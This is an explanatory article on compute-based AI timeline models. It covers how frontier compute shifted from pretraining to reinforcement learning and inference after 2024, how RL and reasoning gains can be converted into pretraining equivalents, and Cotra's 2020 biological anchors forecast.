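# Compute-based AI timeline models after frontier compute shifted from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference

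## What compute-based timeline models measure, and where frontier compute went after 2024

Compute-based timeline models forecast when artificial intelligence will reach some level of capability, such as doing all the work of a human programmer or researcher. The forecaster estimates how much computation, or "compute", that capability requires and when developers will have that much. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010 from an estimate of how many operations per second the human brain performs, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040 (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). Most of the detailed models come from later years, when AI improved mainly through ever larger pretraining runs. From late 2024 developers put much of their additional compute into reinforcement learning and inference, and forecasters had to decide which compute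 to count.

### The quantities

A large language model is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting billions of internal numbers. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and the result is called the base model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. RL is one form of post-training, the industry's term for all training after pretraining. Inference compute, or runtime compute, is the computation used to run a trained model, including any reasoning it produces before an answer.

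The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, lists xAI's training run for Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

Pretraining loss and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are two measures of what a model gains from compute. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, come closer to measuring useful ability, but good models soon reach the top of any single one. The ECI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets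 the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, so a FLOP in a later year does the work of several earlier ones. Physical compute is itself a product of money and hardware, which gives three factors:

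effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose that each year spending on the largest training run triples, hardware delivers 1.5 times as many FLOP per dollar, and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient. Physical compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 a year, and effective compute by a factor of 4.5 × 3.5, or nearly 16. After two years, the largest run uses about 20 times as much physical compute and about 250 times as much effective compute.

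These round numbers are close to the measured ones. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved. For frontier language models since 2020, it estimates growth of about 5 times a year, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6. The algorithmic factor is the least certain of the three. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates it at roughly 3.5 times a year, but infers this from a theoretical model and two families of openly available language models.

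### The forecast in three steps

A forecaster first sets a compute requirement for the target capability, then projects the effective compute that developers will have in each future year. The forecast date is the year the projection crosses the requirement.

Suppose the target requires 10^30 FLOP at today's algorithmic efficiency and the largest run today uses 5×10^26, which is 2,000 times less. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, it closes the gap in about 2.7 years. Growth in physical compute alone, at 4.5 times a year, would take about five. At the faster rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only ten months. If growth in effective compute slowed to three times a year, the same error would move the date by more than two years. The requirement is usually the least certain number in such a model, but rapid growth makes the forecast date much less sensitive to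 it.

For the first step, Moravec and his successors used the brain, while the AI Futures Project extrapolates the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Some models add a feedback loop to the second step, in which AI takes over part of AI research and so raises algorithmic efficiency faster.

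Before 2024, compute-based timeline models were tractable because they assumed that one number, the compute of the largest pretraining run, could stand for all inputs. This assumption required other uses of compute to grow in step with the largest run, but they did not have to be small. For a while, the evidence supported it. Until about 2024, most language models used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each whole-numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, and each was clearly better.

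### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* reported that OpenAI was looking for new techniques to offset slower improvement in its basic models, and that Google faced similar trouble. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, the OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by notably less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and did not consistently beat GPT-4 at programming.

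Reuters found the same complaint at other companies. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) cited three people with knowledge of delays and disappointing results at major labs trying to outperform GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scale, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The article gave several practical reasons: developers had used up the easily accessible text, large runs suffered hardware failures, and power was short. Orion became GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Two former employees told Fortune that the company had first meant it to be GPT-5 (Nusca, 2025, *What caused OpenAI's $19.6 billion pivot*).

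These accounts come from unnamed insiders and from people with companies to promote (Sutskever had just founded one on a different approach). OpenAI's releases are better evidence of where it saw gains. In September 2024 it released o1, its first reasoning model, which it made by training a base model further. o1 works through a problem in many steps and can use more inference compute on harder questions. OpenAI previewed a successor, o3, in December and reported that it solved 25% of FrontierMath, a private set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* notes that OpenAI had sponsored FrontierMath.

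GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to stay on its predecessors' trend. Epoch AI concluded that its final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though the exact figures are uncertain. Compute fell because post-training had become a less expensive way to improve performance. With the new RL methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and post-training still cost about a hundredth as much. Epoch gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same performance would take $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with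 the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks this would have taken more experiments and training tasks than the company had, at a time when Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023.

A forecaster could interpret this episode in two ways, which both fit the release of GPT-5 but lead to different forecasts for the years after it. The first treats the tenfold saving as a jump in algorithmic efficiency, in which case effective compute kept rising and the three-step model still holds. The second treats RL compute as a separate input that started near zero, grew very fast and would have to slow once it made up a large part of the budget.

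### How developers divided their compute

The final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, a small part of its 2024 compute spending. From press reports of company documents, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion that year on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and about $2 billion on research. The documents listed research at $1 billion a year, with the cost spread over "multiple years", which Epoch guessed meant two. Training and research together come to about $5 billion, roughly three-quarters of the total.

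Much of that $500 million is an outside estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For o1, o3 and their smaller versions, it assumed 1% to 30% of the base model's training compute, a range that suggests how little anyone outside the company knew about the size of the early RL runs.

Later disclosures suggest that OpenAI was not unusual. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of the final runs for the companies' released models. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, against 9.6% at OpenAI. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales,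 synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

Even if final training runs use only a small share of a lab's research compute, their size can still track the total as long as that share stays constant. But the share changed. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its flagship model went from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which used a smaller training run. Total capacity grew even faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many. Inference took roughly half of the company's compute in 2025, up from about a quarter the year before. Anyone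 who tracked OpenAI only by its flagship training runs over those two years would have seen no growth.

Overall growth also continued. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year.

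### The case that pretraining never slowed

Some analysts argue that returns to pretraining have not plateaued. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tests this using Meta's Llama 3 family, eight text models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Meta released them within eight months, so their algorithms differ little and most of the difference in performance should come from compute. The essay fits a relation between pretraining compute and benchmark scores, then uses it to predict how well a model with ten times GPT-4's compute should score. GPT-4.5 matches or exceeds the prediction. On this account, pretraining compute kept improving models at its usual rate, and developers shifted away from it because the same money produced larger gains elsewhere.

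GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4, and OpenAI's algorithms and data presumably improved in that time, so part of the model's gain may not have come from the extra compute. A result that only matches the trend is therefore less impressive than it looks, but it is still evidence against the strong claim that larger pretraining runs had stopped working.

A different objection concerns the quantity of pretraining compute, which by most measures kept rising. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its November 2026 version, reports that training compute for frontier language models is still growing fivefold a year. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it more than fiftyfold. The largest training runs produced models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, that did not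 clearly beat smaller rivals.

The delay between training and release also made the pause look longer than it was. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 from May to September 2024 but didn't release it until 2025. Adding the new RL methods to a base model of that size took even longer. On this reading, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, were the first models to combine larger pretraining with the new methods, and the apparent pause was a gap between two generations of hardware.

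Epoch's analysis of GPT-5 supports the same view. By one estimate, RL compute was growing tenfold every four months. In September 2025 Epoch expected that this growth could not last much more than another year, because RL would by then take up a large part of the training budget. After that, a developer that wanted more RL would have to pay for a larger run overall. The dissenters seem to have the stronger argument about quantity, and the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 is hard to reconcile with a lasting plateau. But for at least two years the largest pretraining run was a poor guide to the best available model, and forecasters have to account for such periods even if they end.

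### Three questions for any compute-based forecast

A compute-based timeline model may count only the compute used in the final training run, or it may also include compute for RL, experiments and inference, each of which has grown at a different rate.

A timeline model that adds up FLOP treats an operation in pretraining as equal to one in RL, though for a time an extra operation in RL improved AI systems far more. Weighting them differently requires a conversion rate between the two, and there is little evidence for what that rate should be.

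GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, which should count against a forecast that ties capability to the size of the largest training run. But a defender of the forecast can always attribute the difference to algorithmic progress. If nothing limits how much can be attributed this way, no model release could count against the forecast.

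## What reinforcement learning and inference added between GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Their pretraining losses were almost the same, but o3 was far more capable. This makes the pair a rough natural experiment in which pretraining is nearly fixed, so most of the difference in capability has to come from RL and longer reasoning at inference.

### The two models

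The losses come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage and so does not measure whatever RL adds. His examples included GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 on a capability index at roughly equal loss, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), on a Japanese news site, lists the figures for four OpenAI models, and the last column below adds the public scores from Epoch AI.

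| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

Anthropic's index is its own version of the ECI, built from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable to Epoch AI's. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points on Anthropic's index and 18 on Epoch's public one. Epoch's 90% intervals, 124 to 131 for GPT-4o and 145 to 149 for o3, are consistent with either gap.

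The small difference in loss explains very little of o3's improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. At that rate, o3's loss, which was 0.002 below GPT-4o's, would account for less than one point. The best guess in AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that OpenAI made its reasoning models by further training base models such as GPT-4o, which would explain why the losses are so close.

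Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its loss data for a change in its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the units a model reads. That change came with GPT-4o, so it should not affect a comparison between GPT-4o and later models. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

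### The gap in years of progress

ECI points have no meaning outside the index, but annual rates of gain let us convert the gap into time. Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, while the best reasoning models have gained 14 a year since September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI split the data by date and found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after.

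OpenAI took 11 months to get from GPT-4o to o3, a gain of 22 points. At the older slopes, frontier progress would take between 2.8 and 3.7 years to cover that gap, and at the newer slopes about a year and a half. Using Epoch's smaller gap of 18 points, it would take between 2.3 and 3 years at the older slopes and about 15 months at the newer ones.

The older slopes are the better baseline for what RL and reasoning replaced, because the newer slopes already include their effect. But the older slopes also include some gains from better post-training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October update, for example, gained three points with almost no change in loss and without long reasoning. Pretraining alone would therefore probably have taken longer than three years to add 22 points.

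### Why RL and reasoning cannot be separated

o3 differs from GPT-4o in two ways at once. OpenAI trained it with much more RL, and it writes out far more reasoning before it answers. To separate the effects, an experimenter would need the score of each model with short reasoning and with long reasoning. The comparison supplies only two of those four scores: GPT-4o with short answers, and o3 with long ones.

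*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, comes closer to a full set with Anthropic's models. It compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it, at different lengths of reasoning. At equal length, the reasoning model did only slightly better. It improved much more when it used about 30 times as many tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time.

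Ord concludes that most of the gain came from inference. But RL made the longer reasoning useful, since a model without that training gains little from 30 times as many tokens. The largest part of the improvement therefore needed both, and any split between them is a convention. METR's researchers have since hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If they are right, a model's score at a single reasoning length is a poor summary of what it gained from training.

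The split between RL and inference affects cost because a developer pays for RL once but pays for reasoning every time someone uses the model. If a capability needs 30 times as much inference compute, a lab can demonstrate it long before it can afford to offer it widely.

### Converting the new compute into pretraining

A timeline model that counts effective compute needs a single unit. Forecasters have three ways to convert RL and inference into pretraining equivalents, and these produce very different estimates for o3.

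Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement from pretraining alone. Epoch AI's tenfold saving for GPT-5 is an estimate of this kind. The slopes above give a rough figure for o3. At 6 points a year, non-reasoning models would take about 3.7 years to improve by 22 points. If effective compute grew 16-fold a year over that time, the compute-equivalent gain is 16^(22/6), or about 26,000. If training compute only tripled in the two and a half years after GPT-4, while algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, effective compute grew about 5.4-fold a year and the gain is about 500.

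So the estimate depends heavily on how fast effective compute was growing, at a time when few developers disclosed their training runs. It also depends on which benchmarks are used, because RL has helped most in mathematics and programming. It assumes that more pretraining would eventually have produced the same improvement. For problems that take thousands of steps of reasoning, a model that answers at once might never catch up however much pretraining it had, in which case the gain would have no finite value.

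A trade-off curve connects the combinations of training and inference compute that reach the same performance. Ord cites early estimates from Jones (2021), who studied programs that play board games, and from Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI (2023). Both imply that 1,000 times as much inference compute is worth about 100 times as much training compute. If the relation is a power law, multiplying inference compute by some factor is worth multiplying training compute by that factor to the power of two-thirds. Thirty times as much inference compute is then worth about ten times as much pretraining compute.

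Both estimates predate reasoning models, and RL has since changed how much a model gains from additional inference. For reasoning models, Ord finds that 100 times as much inference often raises a score from 20% to 80%, especially on benchmarks that require a lot of reasoning. Other model and benchmark pairs improve more slowly or level off below 80%, and once a score levels off, no amount of inference can substitute for training.

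### How performance grows with RL compute

RL scaling curves relate performance directly to RL compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large systematic study, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Every 100 training steps they gave it 1,000 problems it had not trained on, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share it solved. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

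R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the share of problems solved after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves.

Suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 61%, with C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. It reaches 45.5% after 10,000 GPU-hours and 58% after 100,000. Another tenfold increase, to a million, adds less than three percentage points.

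Within the study, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely matched the results up to 100,000. The performance ceiling depended on the training recipe. Using higher numerical precision in one part of the model raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while several other common techniques mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. Some methods that looked better in small runs did worse in large ones.

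A larger base model also changes the curve. *The Art of Scaling* includes runs on a much larger model, which matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). If a better base model makes RL several times more productive, pretraining and RL compute are complements. The value of one then depends on how much of the other a developer has already used, which is a problem for any fixed exchange rate between them. Pachocki similarly describes AI methods in general as mostly harnessing the intelligence that pretraining creates.

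These curves are also a weak basis for long forecasts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute and finds that both fit very well, because most RL runs end long before they reach a plateau. In mathematics, extrapolation was highly reliable only up to about twice the compute, and results varied more in coding and planning. Forecasters usually need to extrapolate by a factor of ten or more. The ceiling also applies to only one model and one set of problems, so a developer that writes new, harder tasks gets a new curve.

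### Ord's exchange rate

Ord's estimate uses OpenAI's charts of much larger models. When OpenAI announced o1, it plotted the model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, against RL compute and against inference compute. A roughly hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a similar increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope was therefore about half as steep, and at that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

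OpenAI's later chart of o1 and o3 in training also shows accuracy on another version of the AIME rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. o3 was trained with about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and matched its performance with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar factor on programming and science tests. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it used.

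Combining this with the older trade-off estimates gives a chain of approximate equivalences:

1,000,000 × RL ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 100 × pretraining

Each of these gives a gain of roughly one GPT generation. Ten times as much RL gives about the same gain as three times as much inference or 2.2 times as much pretraining.

For o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute is worth about as much as a 22-fold increase in pretraining compute. If o3 also reasoned 30 times longer than GPT-4o, as in the Claude comparison, that adds another factor of ten, for a total of about 200. The compute-equivalent gain calculated from the ECI slopes was between 500 and 26,000. In a model where effective compute grows 16-fold a year, using 26,000 instead of 200 moves the forecast date by about 21 months.

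Ord's rate also has weaknesses. The slopes come from one company and mainly from one kind of test. If o1's reasoning grew longer during RL training, some of the gain that the training chart shows for RL came from inference. The last step in deriving the rate relies on estimates that predate reasoning models. The rate also conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute around the time of GPT-5. By Ord's rate, tripling post-training compute would help only as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 1.4. Epoch's finding may reflect large early gains from methods that were still new, whereas Ord's rate is an average over several orders of magnitude.

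### The catch-up argument

If RL scales so poorly, its rapid gains need an explanation. Ord's is that RL started from almost nothing. Suppose that pretraining costs 100 units of compute and RL costs 1:

| RL | Pretraining | Total | Total compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
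| 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

A developer can increase RL compute a hundredfold while only doubling its total training compute. Another tenfold increase in RL multiplies that total by 5.5, and RL then makes up almost all of it.

Real models have moved through this table quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, its early reasoning model, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL compute had matched pretraining compute. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close, and he expected perhaps one or two more jumps before cheap RL scaling ended.

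Growth in RL compute could slow sharply. At the rate Epoch AI cited, tenfold every four months, RL compute would grow from 1 unit to 100 in eight months. If total training compute then grew fivefold a year, the next tenfold increase in RL compute would take about a year.

At Ord's exchange rate, RL compute growing tenfold every four months, or 1,000-fold a year, is worth a tenfold annual increase in pretraining compute. If pretraining compute also grows fivefold a year and the gains multiply, the combined growth is worth 50-fold a year. After the catch-up, RL compute can grow only as fast as the rest of the budget, fivefold a year, and the combined figure falls to about 8.5-fold. Since capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, on these assumptions progress would be 2.4 times as fast as from pretraining alone during the catch-up and 1.3 times as fast afterwards, so most of the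 acceleration would be temporary. Including algorithmic progress makes both ratios smaller.

### The break in the trend

Progress on several measures of capability sped up in 2024. Epoch AI finds that frontier progress accelerated by 90% on the ECI in April and by 40% on METR's time horizon in October. The April date is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. It is probably uncertain by some months because there are so few record-setting models to fit, but it could also mean that RL was improving models before long reasoning arrived. Scores from before 2023 are especially uncertain.

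Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more careful test that uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress, and another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. The rest allowed for a change of slope at some date or for continuous acceleration, including a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date.

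A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how accurately they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on later models, then added one more observation and repeated. The main score was the average error over the next six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four different ways and checked whether dropping individual observations changed the ranking.

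Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. On individual measures, several accelerating curves did about as well, so the test does not establish an exact growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and RL works best. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

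### A step or a steeper slope

The scores of o1 and o3 fit Epoch's combination of a jump and a steeper line. o1, the first model OpenAI trained to reason at length, scored 14 points above GPT-4o on the public ECI, although OpenAI had used relatively little RL on it. o3 had about ten times as much RL and scored another 4 points higher.

Progress after o3 was faster than it had been before the jump. By Epoch AI's scores, Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166, which is a gain of about 13 points a year since o3. If the jump had been the whole effect and progress had then returned to its old rate of about 6 points a year, the frontier would have been at 154 that month, below that interval.

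That record doesn't show that RL alone can sustain the faster pace. The leading labs may still have been catching up for part of the period, and pretraining began to improve again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The ECI could have kept rising at a steady rate while the main source of the gains changed from RL to pretraining. Epoch's eight curves cannot rule this out, since none of them describes a temporary acceleration.

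The frontier also combines companies that adopted RL at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread begun in 2024, argues that the 2024 break was in OpenAI's trend, and that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it scaled up RL for reasoning, and the industry's trend followed whichever company was ahead. A forecaster who treated the two episodes as successive doublings of the whole frontier would expect progress at four times the original rate, which the ECI does not support.

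The choice of slope can shift a forecast by years. A capability 30 points above o3 would arrive in mid-2027 at 14 points a year, but not until spring 2030 at 6 points a year. The faster slope has predicted progress better so far, but a forecaster who extrapolates it must assume that another source of progress takes over whenever the growth of RL slows.

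## Biological anchors, the 2020 forecast from the brain's computing power

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), often shortened to Bio Anchors, was the landmark compute-based forecast of the early 2020s. Ajeya Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and it dates from the summer of 2020, four years before the first reasoning model. She estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median date was 2050, but when she released the draft, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its estimates as "very much in flux".

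### From the brain to a training run

Nobody knew how much compute a transformative model would need, so Cotra took the human brain as evidence that some finite amount is enough. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Her central estimate of the brain's computing power was 10^15 FLOP per second. She expected human-engineered models to be somewhat less efficient than the brain, so she assumed a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a human does in one second, which for text is three or four words.

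Cotra estimated the model's parameter count from the FLOP per second it would use. Ordinary neural networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and a network working at human speed might run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. From these ranges Cotra settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing the model's FLOP per second by this figure gives 3×10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

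The training requirement is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the model's FLOP per subjective second and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points it must learn from, which grows a little more slowly than the model does, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon length: how much experience, in subjective seconds, the training process needs before it can tell whether a change made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets such a signal about once a second. A model that works on a project for a month and learns only whether it succeeded gets one signal a month, and each costs more than two million times as much. (H is unrelated to the time horizon that METR (2026) measures.)

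### The six anchors

Cotra called the horizon length H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered values from one second to several years plausible. She therefore split the brain-sized neural network into three anchors with different horizons, and added three anchors based on other biological facts.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
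| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per signal | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per signal | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per signal | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

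The last 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's compute would not be enough, in which case she assumed no transformative AI this century. Epoch AI's 2022 summary gives slightly different weights, 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one.

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because human products tend to cost far more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She then assigned less probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP on AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, so she reasoned that if 10^24 were enough, somebody would probably have built the model already. This adjustment raised the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

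To estimate evolution's computation, Cotra assumed that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with a brain like a nematode worm's, performing about 10,000 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. The genome anchor is based on the assumption that a search over something as compact as DNA, 750 megabytes, could find a brain-like learner. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such an architecture quickly. She kept the anchor mainly as a guess at how much of a larger network's training would need long horizons.

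### One anchor from the brain to a date

The medium-horizon anchor has a median H of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. In an example about learning video games, Cotra uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. A network with 3×10^14 parameters then needs about 6.5×10^14 data points, and the requirement is

10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5×10^14 ≈ 2×10^35 FLOP

Her published median, 3×10^34, is seven times lower, presumably because she combined whole probability distributions rather than single values. The rest of the calculation uses her figure.

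That is the requirement with 2020 algorithms. For this anchor Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve it every two years, up to a total gain of 1,000-fold. As Epoch AI describes the other projections, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. If the largest run costs $1 billion in 2025, the projections meet in 2043:

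| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest run | FLOP it buys | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4×10^17 | $1 billion | 4×10^26 | 5×10^33 |
| 2030 | 1.6×10^18 | $5.7 billion | 9×10^27 | 9×10^32 |
| 2035 | 6.4×10^18 | $32 billion | 2×10^29 | 1.7×10^32 |
| 2040 | 2.6×10^19 | $181 billion | 5×10^30 | 3×10^31 |
| 2043 | 5.9×10^19 | $512 billion | 3×10^31 | 3×10^31 |

The compute in the top row is close to the 5×10^26 FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025.

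This anchor is a fair guide to the whole model, because 35% of the weight lies on anchors that require less compute and 35% on anchors that require more or on no anchor. But 2043 is earlier than Cotra's median. In her projection the requirement doesn't reach its floor until 2100, so algorithmic progress has to slow down before then. If it had delivered a hundredfold gain by 2043 instead of a thousandfold one, a tenfold gap would remain. Spending would be at or near its limit, since $512 billion is 1% of a $51 trillion economy, and cheaper hardware alone would take about eight more years to close the gap, until 2051.

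Later accounts of the forecast give dates from 2050 to 2053. According to Epoch AI, the model's output was 2052, with an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra then rounded this to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also gives 2050, while comparisons with later versions of the model sometimes use 2053.

### Sparse rewards and the horizon length

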